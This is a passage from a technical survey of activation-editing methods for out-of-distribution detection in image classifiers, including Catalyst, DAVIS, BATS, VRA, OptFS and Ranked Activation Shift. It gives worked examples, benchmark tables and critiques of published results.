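Averaging a feature map into a single activation hides how the values vary within the map. For example, maps with the values (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both have a mean of 1, but their maximums are 1 and 4, and their standard deviations are 0 and 1.73.

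Catalyst computes one statistic for each map, either its mean, standard deviation or maximum. It caps each value at c, as ReAct does, sums the results to get a factor γ, and multiplies the detection score by γ. The cap is a percentile of the statistic on ID images. Hassan and colleagues choose the percentile by testing how well the detector separates ID images from copies with added noise.

The six-unit example has no feature maps, but the mean-based version of Catalyst needs only the activations. With a ceiling of c = 3, γ is 10 for **u** and 6 for **v**, because the ceiling reduces the 7 in **v** to 3. Multiplying by the energy scores of 8.0 and 10.0 gives 80 and 60, which is the right order. Without the ceiling, γ would be 10 for both inputs and the order would stay wrong.

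The mean is a useful control, because it contains nothing that averaging discards. If lost information explains Catalyst's success, the standard deviation and the maximum should work better. They do on CIFAR with a ResNet-18, but not on ImageNet with a ResNet-50:

| Average FPR95 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 35.50% | 70.21% | 57.48% |
| SCALE | 21.05% | 48.10% | 21.89% |
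| Catalyst, mean | 24.85% | 52.93% | 28.42% |
| Catalyst, standard deviation | 17.72% | 46.29% | 29.75% |
| Catalyst, maximum | 16.59% | 45.96% | 29.89% |
| Catalyst, mean, with ReAct | 19.88% | 41.93% | 17.02% |
| Catalyst, maximum, with ReAct | 13.19% | 34.66% | 17.64% |

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, then, the benefit comes from multiplying by the clipped total activation, which a detector could compute from the ordinary penultimate activations. Catalyst beats SCALE on this network only when combined with ReAct. Hassan and colleagues report a 22.25% reduction in FPR95 relative to SCALE on ImageNet, which is a drop of 4.87 percentage points.

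They also multiplied γ by a score from k-nearest neighbours (KNN), which measures the distance from an image's activations to those of similar training images. On ResNet-50, they report that this lowered FPR95 from 64.05% for KNN alone to 31.11% and raised AUROC from 95.56% to 98.46%. The combined method can't have both an FPR95 of 31.11% and an AUROC of 98.46%. At that FPR95, 31.11% of OOD images score above the lowest 5% of ID images, so at least 1.56% of pairs of one ID and one OOD image are in the wrong order and AUROC can't exceed 98.44%. The 95.56% AUROC for KNN alone is also doubtful, since *DAVIS* reports 81.78% on the same architecture, with nearly the same FPR95.

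Hassan and colleagues estimate that using the mean adds less than 0.0001% to the computation for a ResNet-50 image, and using the standard deviation adds less than 0.01%. Catalyst changes only the score, so the predicted class stays the same. Its gains on near-OOD images are small, however. In their test with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, it improved only marginally on SCALE.

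### DAVIS: different activations

DAVIS puts the same statistics into the activation vector. One version replaces each penultimate activation with the mean of its feature map plus γ times the standard deviation, where γ is now a fixed setting. The other uses the map's maximum instead. The detector then applies an existing method, such as SCALE, DICE or KNN, to the new vector.

With γ = 0.5, the map with the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 gives an activation of 1.87 instead of 1, while the map with four equal values still gives 1. DAVIS therefore strengthens units that respond strongly to one part of the image. Hassan and colleagues use γ = 0.5 for older ImageNet networks such as ResNet-50, 2 for newer ones, and 3 for CIFAR. They again choose these values using noisy copies of ID images.

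As with Catalyst, the maximum helps most on CIFAR. Using the maximum reduces DICE's average FPR95 from 30.92% to 10.46% for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and from 56.90% to 33.38% for one trained on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, using the maximum with SCALE is slightly worse than SCALE alone (25.12% compared with 24.76%), while the version with the standard deviation is 2 points better.

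The near-OOD results on ResNet-50 show very little benefit on the two sets from OpenOOD. The version with the standard deviation changes SCALE's AUROC from 77.36% to 77.37% on SSB-Hard and from 85.39% to 85.60% on NINCO. Most of the average gain comes from ImageNet-O, where AUROC rises from 59.87% to 63.76%. (The published table labels these results as a combination with KNN, but KNN alone has an AUROC of only 59.51% on SSB-Hard, so the combination was probably with SCALE.)

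DAVIS makes a larger difference on some newer networks, including ones where SCALE fails because activations can be negative. On EfficientNet-B0, adding DAVIS to SCALE raises average AUROC from 56.31% to 88.06%. On Swin-B, a transformer, DAVIS works best combined with KNN, and average AUROC rises from 86.96% to 91.59%. Neither DAVIS nor Catalyst applies directly to a network such as ViT-B/16, which doesn't average feature maps before its last layer. DAVIS computes the same statistics as Catalyst, so the edit itself should add similarly little computation.

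Hassan and colleagues also compare DAVIS with the published results for AdaSCALE. They report that DAVIS with KNN lowers FPR95 from 46.24% to 31.66% on Swin-B, and that AdaSCALE is better by 4.52 points on ResNet-50. But the two papers almost certainly calculate FPR95 differently. For the energy score on Swin-B, over the same four far-OOD sets, Regmi reports an FPR95 of 96.08%, while the figures in *DAVIS* average 77.08%, even though the AUROCs are almost equal (63.99% and 63.49%).

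Comparing the methods by AUROC is fairer and doesn't change which one leads on each network. On Swin-B, DAVIS with KNN averages 92.65% over the four sets, and AdaSCALE-L averages 87.97%. On ResNet-50, AdaSCALE-A averages 96.14%, and DAVIS with SCALE averages 95.13%.

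## Edits fitted to the training activations

The methods in this section derive their edit from measurements of a network's activations on training images, whereas ReAct, ASH and SCALE each apply a hand-chosen operation with a percentile to tune. Some use only each unit's mean and standard deviation. Others fit a curve that maps old values to new ones, and Ranked Activation Shift replaces an image's activation values entirely.

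### Typical ranges: BATS and LAPS

ReAct caps every unit at the same value, but a value that is ordinary for one unit may be extreme for another. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, therefore give each unit its own range. Their method, BATS, moves any value outside that range to its nearer end. They argue that classifiers handle extreme values badly because such values are rare during training.

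BATS takes its range from batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer's outputs on training images have mean μ and standard deviation σ, where μ and σ are the layer's learned shift and scale. BATS limits the layer's outputs to the interval from μ − λσ to μ + λσ before they reach the ReLU, where λ is a hyperparameter. The network already stores μ and σ, so BATS needs no training images. Using it on a network without batch normalisation would require collecting the statistics from training images.

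Suppose λ = 1. BATS then limits a channel with μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.5 to the range −0.3 to 0.7, but only the upper limit matters because activations are never negative after the ReLU. A channel with μ = 1 and σ = 0.2 has a range of 0.8 to 1.2, so BATS also raises values below 0.8 to 0.8, whereas ReAct never raises an activation.

Zhu and colleagues explain the benefit as a trade-off between variance and bias. If the values follow a normal distribution, the share of the variance that remains after the edit is:

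C(λ) = 2Φ(λ) − 1 − 2λφ(λ) + 2λ²(1 − Φ(λ))

The bias is the drop in the average activation after the ReLU, σφ(λ) − λσ(1 − Φ(λ)). ReAct's expected reduction has the same formula when its ceiling is μ + λσ.

| λ | Share of the variance that remains | Drop in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 0.008σ |
| 1 | 52% | 0.083σ |
| 0.5 | 19% | 0.198σ |

A moderate λ removes much of the variance and hardly changes the average. The analysis covers only ID images, so it does not imply that OOD scores will fall. Less variable ID scores can improve detection even if OOD scores stay the same. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID images sits near the bottom of the ID scores, so reducing their spread around the same average raises the threshold, and fewer OOD images pass it.

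On the ImageNet ResNet-50, with the older suite of four OOD sets, Zhu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 27.11% for BATS, 32.22% for ReAct and 58.16% for the energy score. The respective AUROCs are 94.28%, 92.95% and 85.82%. Much of the gain over ReAct comes from Textures, where FPR95 fell from 51.31% to 38.90%; on Places the two methods are nearly equal. On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, BATS lowered the energy score's average FPR95 from 40.95% to 33.26%, but raised its FPR95 on TinyImageNet from 17.58% to 25.17%. ReAct also raised the energy score's FPR95 on cropped LSUN scenes.

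*Exploring Channel-Aware Typical Features for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduces LAPS, which replaces the single λ with separate values for each channel. LAPS sets each channel's range from that channel's mean and standard deviation, then calibrates it against the range of all channels together. In *TSRE*'s version of the rule, each channel has its own multiples of the standard deviation above and below the mean, so the range can be asymmetric, which suits activations with a long upper tail better than BATS does.

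*ITP* (2024), which proposes pruning weights separately for each test image, reports that LAPS with a DenseNet-101 has an average FPR95 of 19.40% and an AUROC of 96.10% on CIFAR-10, and 50.50% and 88.07% on CIFAR-100. *ITP* also criticizes LAPS for using one range per channel for all classes. If a unit responds to stripes, its average over all training images is low, and a range around that average would clip the unit's activation on a normal image of a zebra. The objection is reasonable, but a later test of Ranked Activation Shift found that class-specific statistics don't always help.

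### VRA: deriving the curve from two densities

Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, asked which function g of an activation z would be best if the distributions of ID and OOD activations were both known. They want g to widen the gap between the average ID activation and the average OOD activation, and to change ID activations as little as possible. Their objective is to minimise:

E_ID[(g(z) − z)²] − 2λ(E_ID[g(z)] − E_OOD[g(z)])

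E_ID and E_OOD are averages over ID and OOD activations, and λ (unrelated to the λ of BATS) sets how much change the method tolerates. The paper solves this with the calculus of variations. A shorter route is to treat each value of z separately, because the quantity to minimise is then a quadratic in g(z). Setting its derivative to zero gives:

g(z) = z + λ(1 − p_OOD(z)/p_ID(z))

where p_ID and p_OOD are the two probability densities. If a value is three times as common among OOD activations as among ID activations, the function lowers it by 2λ. If it is half as common, the function raises it by 0.5λ. No value rises by more than λ, but a value that hardly ever occurs on ID images can fall by any amount.

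The gap between the two averages widens. Xu, Lian and colleagues prove a lower bound on the increase, and substituting the formula for g shows that the true increase is exactly twice their bound. But this gap is between average activations, and the detector uses logits. As with ReAct, a wider gap in activations produces a wider gap in logits only for some weights.

The formula also needs the OOD density, which a real detector doesn't have. Xu, Lian and colleagues therefore drew histograms of activations for ImageNet and several OOD sets, computed g from them, and looked at its shape. It lowered very small and very large activations and raised those in between. They imitate this with two simple functions:

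- VRA sets activations below α to zero, lowers those above β to β, and leaves the rest alone.
- VRA+ does the same but also adds a constant γ to the activations between α and β.

Both thresholds are percentiles of ID activations, apparently taken for each unit separately. The candidates for the lower threshold, α, range from the 50th to the 70th percentile, so VRA zeroes at least half of a typical ID image's activations. Like ReAct, VRA uses images of pure noise to choose its settings. Setting the thresholds therefore requires only ID data and noise, but the decision to zero low activations and cap high ones came from looking at OOD images.

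In the six-unit example, with α = 1.5, β = 3 and γ = 0.5, the results are:

| Method | **u** after the edit | **v** after the edit | Energy score of **u** | Energy score of **v** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, c = 3 | (3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| VRA | (3, 3, 2, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| VRA+ | (3.5, 3.5, 2.5, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 2.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 9.5 | 5.5 |

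Pruning removes a supporting unit from **v** but only irrelevant ones from **u**. VRA+ also changes the 7 in **v** to 3 and the 3s in **u** to 3.5, so the overactive unit ends up below the moderately active ones.

With the ImageNet ResNet-50 on the older suite, average FPR95 is 31.43% for ReAct, 25.49% for VRA and 23.31% for VRA+. The corresponding AUROCs are 92.95%, 94.57% and 94.97%. FPR95 on Textures falls from 47.30% with ReAct to 21.47% with VRA, which accounts for more than all of VRA's average improvement over ReAct. On the two scene collections, VRA's FPR95 is higher than ReAct's, by 2.74 points on SUN and 4.00 on Places.

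VRA improved on ReAct with all eleven ImageNet networks in the paper. The largest difference in FPR95 was on VGG-16, an older network without batch normalisation. ReAct raised the energy score's FPR95 on that network from 54.33% to 67.81%, while VRA lowered it to 32.99%. VRA is ReAct with a floor added, so the floor must matter a great deal on VGG-16, though the two methods also set their ceilings differently.

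The CIFAR-100 result is less clear. The main table lists an FPR95 of 47.12% for VRA and 68.45% for the energy score. Another table in the same paper lists 47.12% for VRA combined with ODIN and 53.24% for VRA with the energy score. The edit alone therefore probably lowers FPR95 by about 15 points, rather than 21.

Xu, Lian and colleagues also estimated how well the ideal function could perform. FPR95 on ImageNet was 3.50% with histograms made from all ID and OOD images, and 13.09% with histograms made from a random 1% of them. They took these results as a sign that better approximations could come close to perfect detection. However, a detector for unknown inputs could not use images from the OOD set it will be tested on, as both versions do, or fit its histograms to the images it then classifies, as the first does.

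A further variant, VRA++, adds a term to the energy score instead of editing the activations that enter the last layer. The term is a multiple of the sum of −z² + az over the units, where z is a unit's activation and a is a constant, so moderate activations raise an image's score and very large ones lower it. VRA++ reduced FPR95 to 18.63% on the same ResNet-50.

### OptFS: a multiplier for each range of values

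Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a way to fit a curve to ID data alone. Later papers call the method OptFS. It has four steps:

1. Find the 0.1 and 99.9 percentiles of all training activations, and divide the range between them into 100 intervals of equal width.
2. For each training image and each interval, multiply the activations in the interval by their weights for the predicted class, and add up the products.
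3. Average these sums over the training images. The average for interval k, written Iₖ, is what activations of that size usually contribute to the top logit.
4. At test time, multiply every activation in interval k by a number θₖ proportional to Iₖ, and set activations outside the whole range to zero.

DICE also ranks parts of the network by their average contribution, but it groups the contributions by unit and class, whereas OptFS groups them by the size of the activation.

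The rule comes from an optimisation problem. Let Jₖ be the same average for OOD images. If the edit doesn't change the predicted class, the difference between the average maximum logits of ID and OOD images is:

θ₁(I₁ − J₁) + θ₂(I₂ − J₂) + … + θ₁₀₀(I₁₀₀ − J₁₀₀)

Doubling every multiplier would double this difference without separating the images any better. Zhao and colleagues therefore require the squares of the multipliers to add up to 100, as they would if every multiplier were 1. The best θₖ is then proportional to Iₖ − Jₖ. Jₖ is unknown without OOD data, so they use Iₖ alone.

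In the six-unit example, let the intervals be centred on 1 to 7 and **u** be the only training image. For class A, the two activations of 3 contribute 6 in total and the activation of 2 contributes 2. The activations of 1 contribute nothing because they belong to units that support class B. The multipliers are 2.51 for values near 3, 0.84 for values near 2, and zero for all others. The energy score becomes 16.7 for **u** and 1.8 for **v**, because the 7 in **v** falls in an interval that contributed nothing during training. The gap is unrealistically large because the multipliers were fitted to **u** itself, but the mechanism is the same in a real network. Very large activations are rare on ID images, so their intervals contribute little in total and get small multipliers.

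With real activations from ResNet-50, the curve looks much like those of ReAct and VRA, which supports the idea that the earlier methods used roughly the right shape. The curve gives small activations a negative multiplier, whereas VRA sets them to zero.

Zhao and colleagues found that a simple curve, with ten intervals or fewer, gave most of the improvement on ResNet-50, and that even one interval gave a very large improvement over the energy score. With one interval, the edit removes only the top and bottom 0.1% of values. The lowest activations of a ResNet are zero or nearly zero, so nearly all of that improvement must come from removing the top 0.1%.

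#### Leaving out the OOD term

Zhao and colleagues justify dropping Jₖ with a geometric argument. They treat the averages Iₖ and Jₖ as vectors I and J. If J points in the same direction as I and is shorter, then I − J also points in that direction, and leaving out J changes nothing. They expect J to point in a similar direction to I for OOD images that closely resemble the ID data, and to be short for very different ones.

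The measurements support this on seven of eight OOD sets. For iNaturalist, J is 0.48 times as long as I, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.97. The AUROC is 96.63% without OOD data and 96.53% with it. For ImageNet-O, however, using OOD data raises the AUROC from 59.33% to 70.19%.

For ImageNet-O too, I and J have almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99, but they also have nearly the same length, with a ratio of 0.91. Subtracting two such similar vectors leaves a short one that can point in a very different direction from either. From the published figures, I − J lies roughly 50 degrees away from I for ImageNet-O, compared with about 12 degrees for iNaturalist. The approximation therefore fails when OOD images produce both the same pattern of contributions as in-distribution images and logits of nearly the same size.

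#### Results for OptFS

Zhao and colleagues tested eight OOD sets, which include the older suite, ImageNet-O and handwritten digits. On the two ImageNet networks that use convolutions, the version with the energy score did better than ReAct but no better than VRA:

| Average over eight OOD sets | FPR95, ResNet-50 | AUROC, ResNet-50 | FPR95, MobileNetV2 | AUROC, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
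| Energy score | 60.97% | 81.01% | 61.40% | 82.83% |
| ReAct | 42.29% | 86.54% | 54.19% | 85.37% |
| VRA | 37.97% | 88.58% | 49.98% | 86.83% |
| ASH-S | 34.70% | 90.25% | 43.84% | 88.24% |
| OptFS | 39.75% | 88.56% | 51.77% | 86.62% |

"Optimal" refers to the average difference between maximum logits, which does not account for how widely the scores spread. The optimisation also covers only functions that treat each activation separately, which excludes ASH-S because it depends on the whole vector. OptFS's main advantage over VRA and ASH-S is on transformers, where both do worse than chance.

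On CIFAR-10, OptFS lowered the energy score's average AUROC across three networks from 91.19% to 87.70%. Most of the drop came from a small MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolutions nor attention. On the DenseNet-101, OptFS raised AUROC slightly, from 93.51% to 94.12%. VRA did worse than the energy score on that network, with an FPR95 of 38.41% against 31.72%, although the VRA paper reports a clear gain on the same architecture. Zhao and colleagues kept the original papers' settings, which may not have suited their tests. They report an FPR95 of 82.00% for ReAct on the DenseNet-101, compared with 26.45% in the VRA paper.

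OptFS and VRA both show that the best curve depends on the OOD activations. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives the best curves for Gaussian, Laplace and inverse Gaussian OOD activations, and interprets many existing edits as the best curve under one such assumption. It proposes a piecewise linear curve with seven parameters and breakpoints at quantiles of the ID activations, which can approximate all three. But someone still has to choose the parameters without knowing the OOD data.

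### Ranked Activation Shift

The method of Guglielmo and Masana has no setting to tune. It works in two stages:

1. Before deployment, sort the penultimate activations of each ID image from largest to smallest. Average the largest values over all images, then the second-largest values, and so on. The resulting list is the reference profile.
2. At test time, replace the image's largest activation with the first number in the profile, its second-largest with the second number, and so on. Each unit keeps its place in the vector. Then run the last layer and compute the energy score.

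The paper describes sorting in ascending order in its text and descending order in its algorithm, but either works as long as both stages use the same order. The profile requires ID images but no labels.

Suppose **u** = (3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0) is the reference profile. The edit leaves **u** unchanged. In **v** = (7, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0), the 7 becomes 3, the 2 becomes 3, the 1 becomes 2, and the three zeros become 1, 1 and 0 if ties go by position. The two inputs are now the same vector, with an energy score of 8.0. The edit keeps only the ranking of an image's units, which was the same for both inputs, and discards the total activation, the number of active units and the largest activation.

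The order of the activations can still separate some inputs. The earlier input (7, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0) had the same logits as **u**, 8 and 2, but its two most active units support different classes. The edit turns it into (3, 2, 1, 3, 1, 0), with logits of 6 and 4 and an energy score of 6.1. After the edit, an image gets a high score only if its most active units have large weights for the same class.

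ASH-RAND had already suggested that much of the signal lies in which units are strongest, but it also added random noise. Ranked Activation Shift discards the sizes of the activations without adding noise, so it tests the idea more cleanly. In the table, each cell gives the average AUROC and then the average FPR95, both in percent, on the OpenOOD sets:

| ID data and network | Energy score | ReAct | ASH-S | SCALE | Ranked Activation Shift |
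|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.00 / 48.24 | 89.31 / 51.12 | 82.90 / 77.47 | 85.18 / 71.77 | 90.24 / 40.16 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.15 / 56.26 | 80.52 / 54.93 | 81.52 / 54.29 | 81.29 / 54.60 | 82.09 / 52.31 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.51 / 45.01 | 88.13 / 42.10 | 90.51 / 38.15 | 90.29 / 38.89 | 89.51 / 36.70 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.03 / 50.46 | 87.15 / 42.46 | 89.68 / 35.05 | 90.42 / 34.02 | 86.55 / 40.92 |

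The method beats the energy score in every row, so using only the order of the units works at least as well for detection as using the unedited activations. It is also more consistent than ASH-S and SCALE, which do much worse than the energy score on CIFAR-10. The competing methods had the advantage of settings tuned on separate OOD images.

Guglielmo and Masana's claim that Ranked Activation Shift outperforms all the other methods except on ImageNet with ResNet-50 is true for FPR95 but not for AUROC. By AUROC, ASH-S and SCALE also beat it on ImageNet-200, and ReAct beats it on EfficientNet-B0, with 84.27% against 83.78%. On ResNet-50, SCALE is better by a large margin, 3.87 points of AUROC and 6.90 points of FPR95. SCALE's factor depends on how widely an image's activation is spread over its units. Ranked Activation Shift makes that spread the same for every image, so it probably can't avoid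 doing worse on networks where the spread is informative.

AdaSCALE widens the gap on ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 91.62% and an FPR95 of 29.95%. Ranked Activation Shift has a lower FPR95 than both versions of AdaSCALE in six of eight combinations of ID data and network. Some of the eight use networks whose activations can be negative. Ranked Activation Shift has a higher AUROC than both versions only on CIFAR-10.

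The edit also raises the AUROC of GEN, a score computed from the softmax probabilities, in all four rows of the table. It lowers the AUROC of ViM, which combines the logits with a distance from the training activations, from 84.29% to 82.47% on ImageNet, although Guglielmo and Masana claim an improvement whatever the score.

#### Shifting activations only up or only down

Ranked Activation Shift lowers some activations and raises others. Guglielmo and Masana tested the two effects separately, with one version that only lowers activations above the reference profile and another that only raises those below it. Both versions keep some information about size. With **u** as the profile, the downward version turns **v** into (3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0), the same result as ReAct with a ceiling of 3. The energy score of **v** falls to 6.0, below the 8.0 of **u**. The upward version turns **v** into (7, 3,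 2, 1, 1, 0) and raises its score to 12.0. In this example, the downward version corrects the order of the scores, the upward version makes it worse, and the full method gives a tie.

The measured results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are as follows, with standard deviations in parentheses. OOD figures are averages over the OOD sets.

| ID data and edit | ID energy score | OOD energy score | Gap | Change in AUROC |
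|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, none | 17.16 (4.38) | 12.31 (2.48) | 4.85 | – |
| ImageNet, upward | 17.94 (4.03) | 13.00 (2.20) | 4.94 | +2.17 |
| ImageNet, downward | 16.16 (3.29) | 11.85 (1.96) | 4.31 | +2.01 |
| ImageNet, full | 16.94 (3.12) | 12.55 (1.87) | 4.39 | +2.86 |
| CIFAR-10, none | 9.09 (1.51) | 5.96 (1.69) | 3.13 | – |
| CIFAR-10, upward | 9.32 (1.24) | 6.74 (1.47) | 2.58 | +0.13 |
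| CIFAR-10, downward | 8.47 (1.05) | 5.87 (1.42) | 2.60 | +1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, full | 8.67 (0.84) | 6.66 (1.27) | 2.01 | +0.20 |

The full method brings the average scores of ID and OOD images closer together on both datasets, yet AUROC improves. Guglielmo and Masana conclude that the benefit comes mainly from the smaller spread of scores, and the figures support this. VRA and OptFS both try to move the averages apart, so neither optimises the spread, which seems to matter most here.

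A smaller spread of ID scores helps by raising the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. If ImageNet scores follow a log-normal distribution, the full method raises this threshold from about 11.0 to about 12.3, even though the average ID score falls slightly. The average iNaturalist score only changes from 11.39 to 11.24, so it moves from just above the threshold to well below it.

Guglielmo and Masana also conclude that both directions help and that the full method combines their benefits. The ImageNet results support this, since each direction adds about 2 points and the two together add 2.86. The CIFAR-10 results don't, because the downward shift alone gains 1.53 points and the full method only 0.20. Raising weak activations on CIFAR-10 increases the average OOD score by 0.77 but the average ID score by only 0.23. On house numbers, the downward shift raises AUROC by 0.19 points, while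 the full method lowers it by 2.97.

The downward shift improved AUROC on all 22 OOD tests across the four ID datasets. The upward shift and the full method each lowered AUROC on the same five tests, including SSB-Hard with ImageNet as the ID dataset. The downward shift is therefore safer, although the full method has a larger average gain on three of the four ID datasets. Small differences may not be reliable, because the average gains in this experiment differ from those implied by the main results by up to almost half a point.

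Guglielmo and Masana also built a separate reference profile for each ImageNet class and applied the profile for the class the network predicted. The class profiles did not improve on the single profile, possibly because an OOD image also receives a predicted class, and the edit then gives it the activation values typical of that class.

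## Which layer to edit, and the cost in accuracy and data

Most of the edits described so far change the penultimate activations, just before the last layer. In tests with ReAct and ASH, detection generally got worse the earlier the edited layer was. Editing can also lower the network's classification accuracy, though this is easy to avoid.

### Clipping at earlier layers

ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 consist mainly of four blocks of layers, and the penultimate activations are averages of the fourth block's feature maps. Sun and colleagues applied ReAct's clipping after each block in turn, with these average results:

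| Where ReAct clips | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC | ImageNet, FPR95 | ImageNet, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 90.86% | 68.17% | 84.83% | 74.88% |
| Block 2 | 84.12% | 75.32% | 76.25% | 79.37% |
| Block 3 | 73.40% | 80.91% | 63.87% | 86.46% |
| Block 4 | 59.61% | 87.48% | 31.43% | 92.95% |
| No clipping | 71.93% | 82.82% | 58.41% | 86.17% |

The figures for block 4 match the paper's main results, so they very likely come from clipping the penultimate activations. Clipping at any earlier block raises FPR95 above that of the unedited network. It also lowers AUROC, except at block 3 on ImageNet, where AUROC rises by 0.29 points.

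Sun and colleagues attribute this to early layers detecting simple patterns such as edges, which are common in both ID and OOD images, while features specific to kinds of object appear only in later layers. Consistent with this, their plots show that ImageNet and iNaturalist activations differ less in the early blocks than in later ones.

Clipping at block 1 lowers AUROC on ImageNet from about 86% to 75%. The similarity between ID and OOD activations explains why early clipping doesn't help, but it doesn't explain this drop. Early clipping must also damage information that the later layers need.

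The effect of an edit is easy to predict at the penultimate layer because only a linear layer follows. Lowering an activation by 1 lowers each logit by that unit's weight for the class. The effect is harder to predict at an earlier layer, because the edited activations still have to pass through convolutions, batch normalisation layers and ReLUs that were trained on unedited activations.

Batch normalisation is especially sensitive to a change of scale because its stored statistics stay the same. For example, if a channel has a stored mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an earlier edit that triples the channel's inputs turns a typical value of 2 into 6. That is eight standard deviations above the stored mean, even though the image is ordinary.

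### ASH at earlier layers

Djurisic and colleagues also applied ASH at different layers of an ImageNet ResNet-50 and measured both classification accuracy and detection. In each of the four blocks, they placed the edit just before the final ReLU. The detection figures are averages over the four OOD sets of the older suite.

| Edit and place | FPR95 | AUROC | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH-P, p = 90, block 1 | 93.55% | 59.46% | 28.57% |
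| ASH-P, p = 90, block 2 | 70.45% | 81.45% | 62.78% |
| ASH-P, p = 90, block 3 | 63.38% | 85.83% | 75.36% |
| ASH-S, p = 90, block 3 | 98.51% | 41.39% | 5.21% |
| ASH-S, p = 70, block 3 | 97.72% | 49.50% | 19.32% |
| ASH-S, p = 90, block 4 | 34.69% | 92.11% | 75.83% |
| ASH-B, p = 90, block 4 | 33.74% | 92.37% | 75.70% |
| ASH-S, p = 90, penultimate layer | 22.80% | 95.12% | 74.98% |
| None (energy score) | 58.41% | 86.17% | 76.13% |

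Pruning 90% of the values at block 3 lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point and makes detection only slightly worse than without the edit. But when ASH-S also multiplies the remaining values by its scaling factor, accuracy falls from 75.36% to 5.21%, and the detector ranks OOD images above ID images more often than not. Pruning only 70% of the values doesn't fix this.

Djurisic and colleagues don't explain the collapse, but batch normalisation is a likely cause. Block 4 contains several batch normalisation layers, and each subtracts a mean that stays the same when the activations are scaled. The same kind of scaling at block 4 itself is harmless because only a ReLU, the averaging and the last layer follow. Multiplying every input to a ReLU or an average by a positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor, so the scaling reaches the logits much as it would from the penultimate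 layer.

The paper states that the penultimate layer is best for both detection and accuracy. Its table supports this only for detection, since all three edits that leave accuracy above 75% are at blocks 3 and 4. Editing at block 4 may preserve more accuracy because each of its 2,048 feature maps is still a grid of values. Pruning there can remove most of a map's values but leave the strongest, so the map's average stays positive. At the penultimate layer, pruning 90% of the activations sets 90% of the units to zero.

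The choice of layer can also depend on the score. A KNN detector compares penultimate activations directly, so Djurisic and colleagues placed ASH one step earlier, after block 4 of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With ASH-S at p = 90, FPR95 fell from 27.97% to 24.26% on images of house numbers and from 18.50% to 13.49% on LSUN, but rose from 24.68% to 30.11% on iSUN.

### Evidence for using other layers

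Ranked Activation Shift, which replaces an image's activation values with a reference profile, doesn't depend on large activations being unusual, so it could work at layers where ReAct does not. Guglielmo and Masana applied it separately to each layer of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. They found a noticeable gain over the penultimate layer only on CIFAR-10, from a batch normalisation layer inside block 4. Finding that layer required OOD results, so using it would add a hyperparameter to a method that otherwise has none.

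Guglielmo and Masana also tried editing the output of every block at once. This worked better than editing the penultimate layer alone on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but worse on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. When corrupted ID images also counted as ID, the two versions were almost equal on ImageNet, with average AUROCs of 70.35% for all blocks and 70.25% for the penultimate layer. They concluded that the gains didn't justify the extra complexity.

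A detector can also read intermediate activations without changing them, which leaves the later layers unaffected. ATS (Krumpl and colleagues, 2024) uses intermediate activations for its scaling. According to Regmi, ATS is based on the premise that the final activations may have lost information useful for detection, and its success depends on many training images.

In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) argue that intermediate representations are often more informative than logits. They combine energy scores from several layers, so the detector doesn't depend on choosing the right layer. They also warn that the benefit may vary with the type of change, such as new classes or altered images of known classes. A layer can contain useful information and still be a poor place for an edit, so these findings are compatible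 with their later layer sweep.

*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of this question, tested seven kinds of pretrained image network. It fed each layer's output directly into the network's final classification or projection step and used the top class probability as the score. With ImageNet as the ID data, most networks did best at their final layer. A few earlier layers did better than the final one, but the gains were small and depended on the network.

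Averaging the scores of several layers gave the clearest gains for CLIP, which learned to match images with captions and classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". It hardly changed the results for vision transformers trained with class labels. Meza De la Jara and colleagues say CLIP gains more because its layers represent an image in more varied ways and many of them still agree on the predicted class. In the label-trained networks, early layers spread their probability almost evenly over the classes, so their scores add little.

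To choose which layers to average, the method computes a histogram of the scores of unlabelled ID images for each combination of layers. It selects the combination whose histogram has the lowest entropy, meaning the scores are concentrated in a few bins. On CLIP ViT-B/16, this lowered average FPR95 from 42.27% to 30.70%. FPR95 fell the most on Textures, from 57.34% to 25.51%, but rose on the SUN scenes, from 37.41% to 45.58%.

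These results are weak evidence for moving an activation edit away from the penultimate layer. The study combines scores without editing activations, and its gains are smallest on transformers trained with class labels, which are closest to the classifiers in most editing papers. The penultimate layer remains the best-supported choice for those classifiers.

### Classification accuracy after the edit

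An edit can change the predicted class by changing which logit is largest. The table gives ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy before and after each edit, as measured in the paper that introduced the method.

| Edit | Accuracy without edit | Accuracy with edit | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, p = 90 | 75.08% | 73.75% | −1.33 |
| ASH-B, p = 65 | 76.13% | 74.12% | −2.01 |
| ASH-S, p = 90 | 76.13% | 74.98% | −1.15 |
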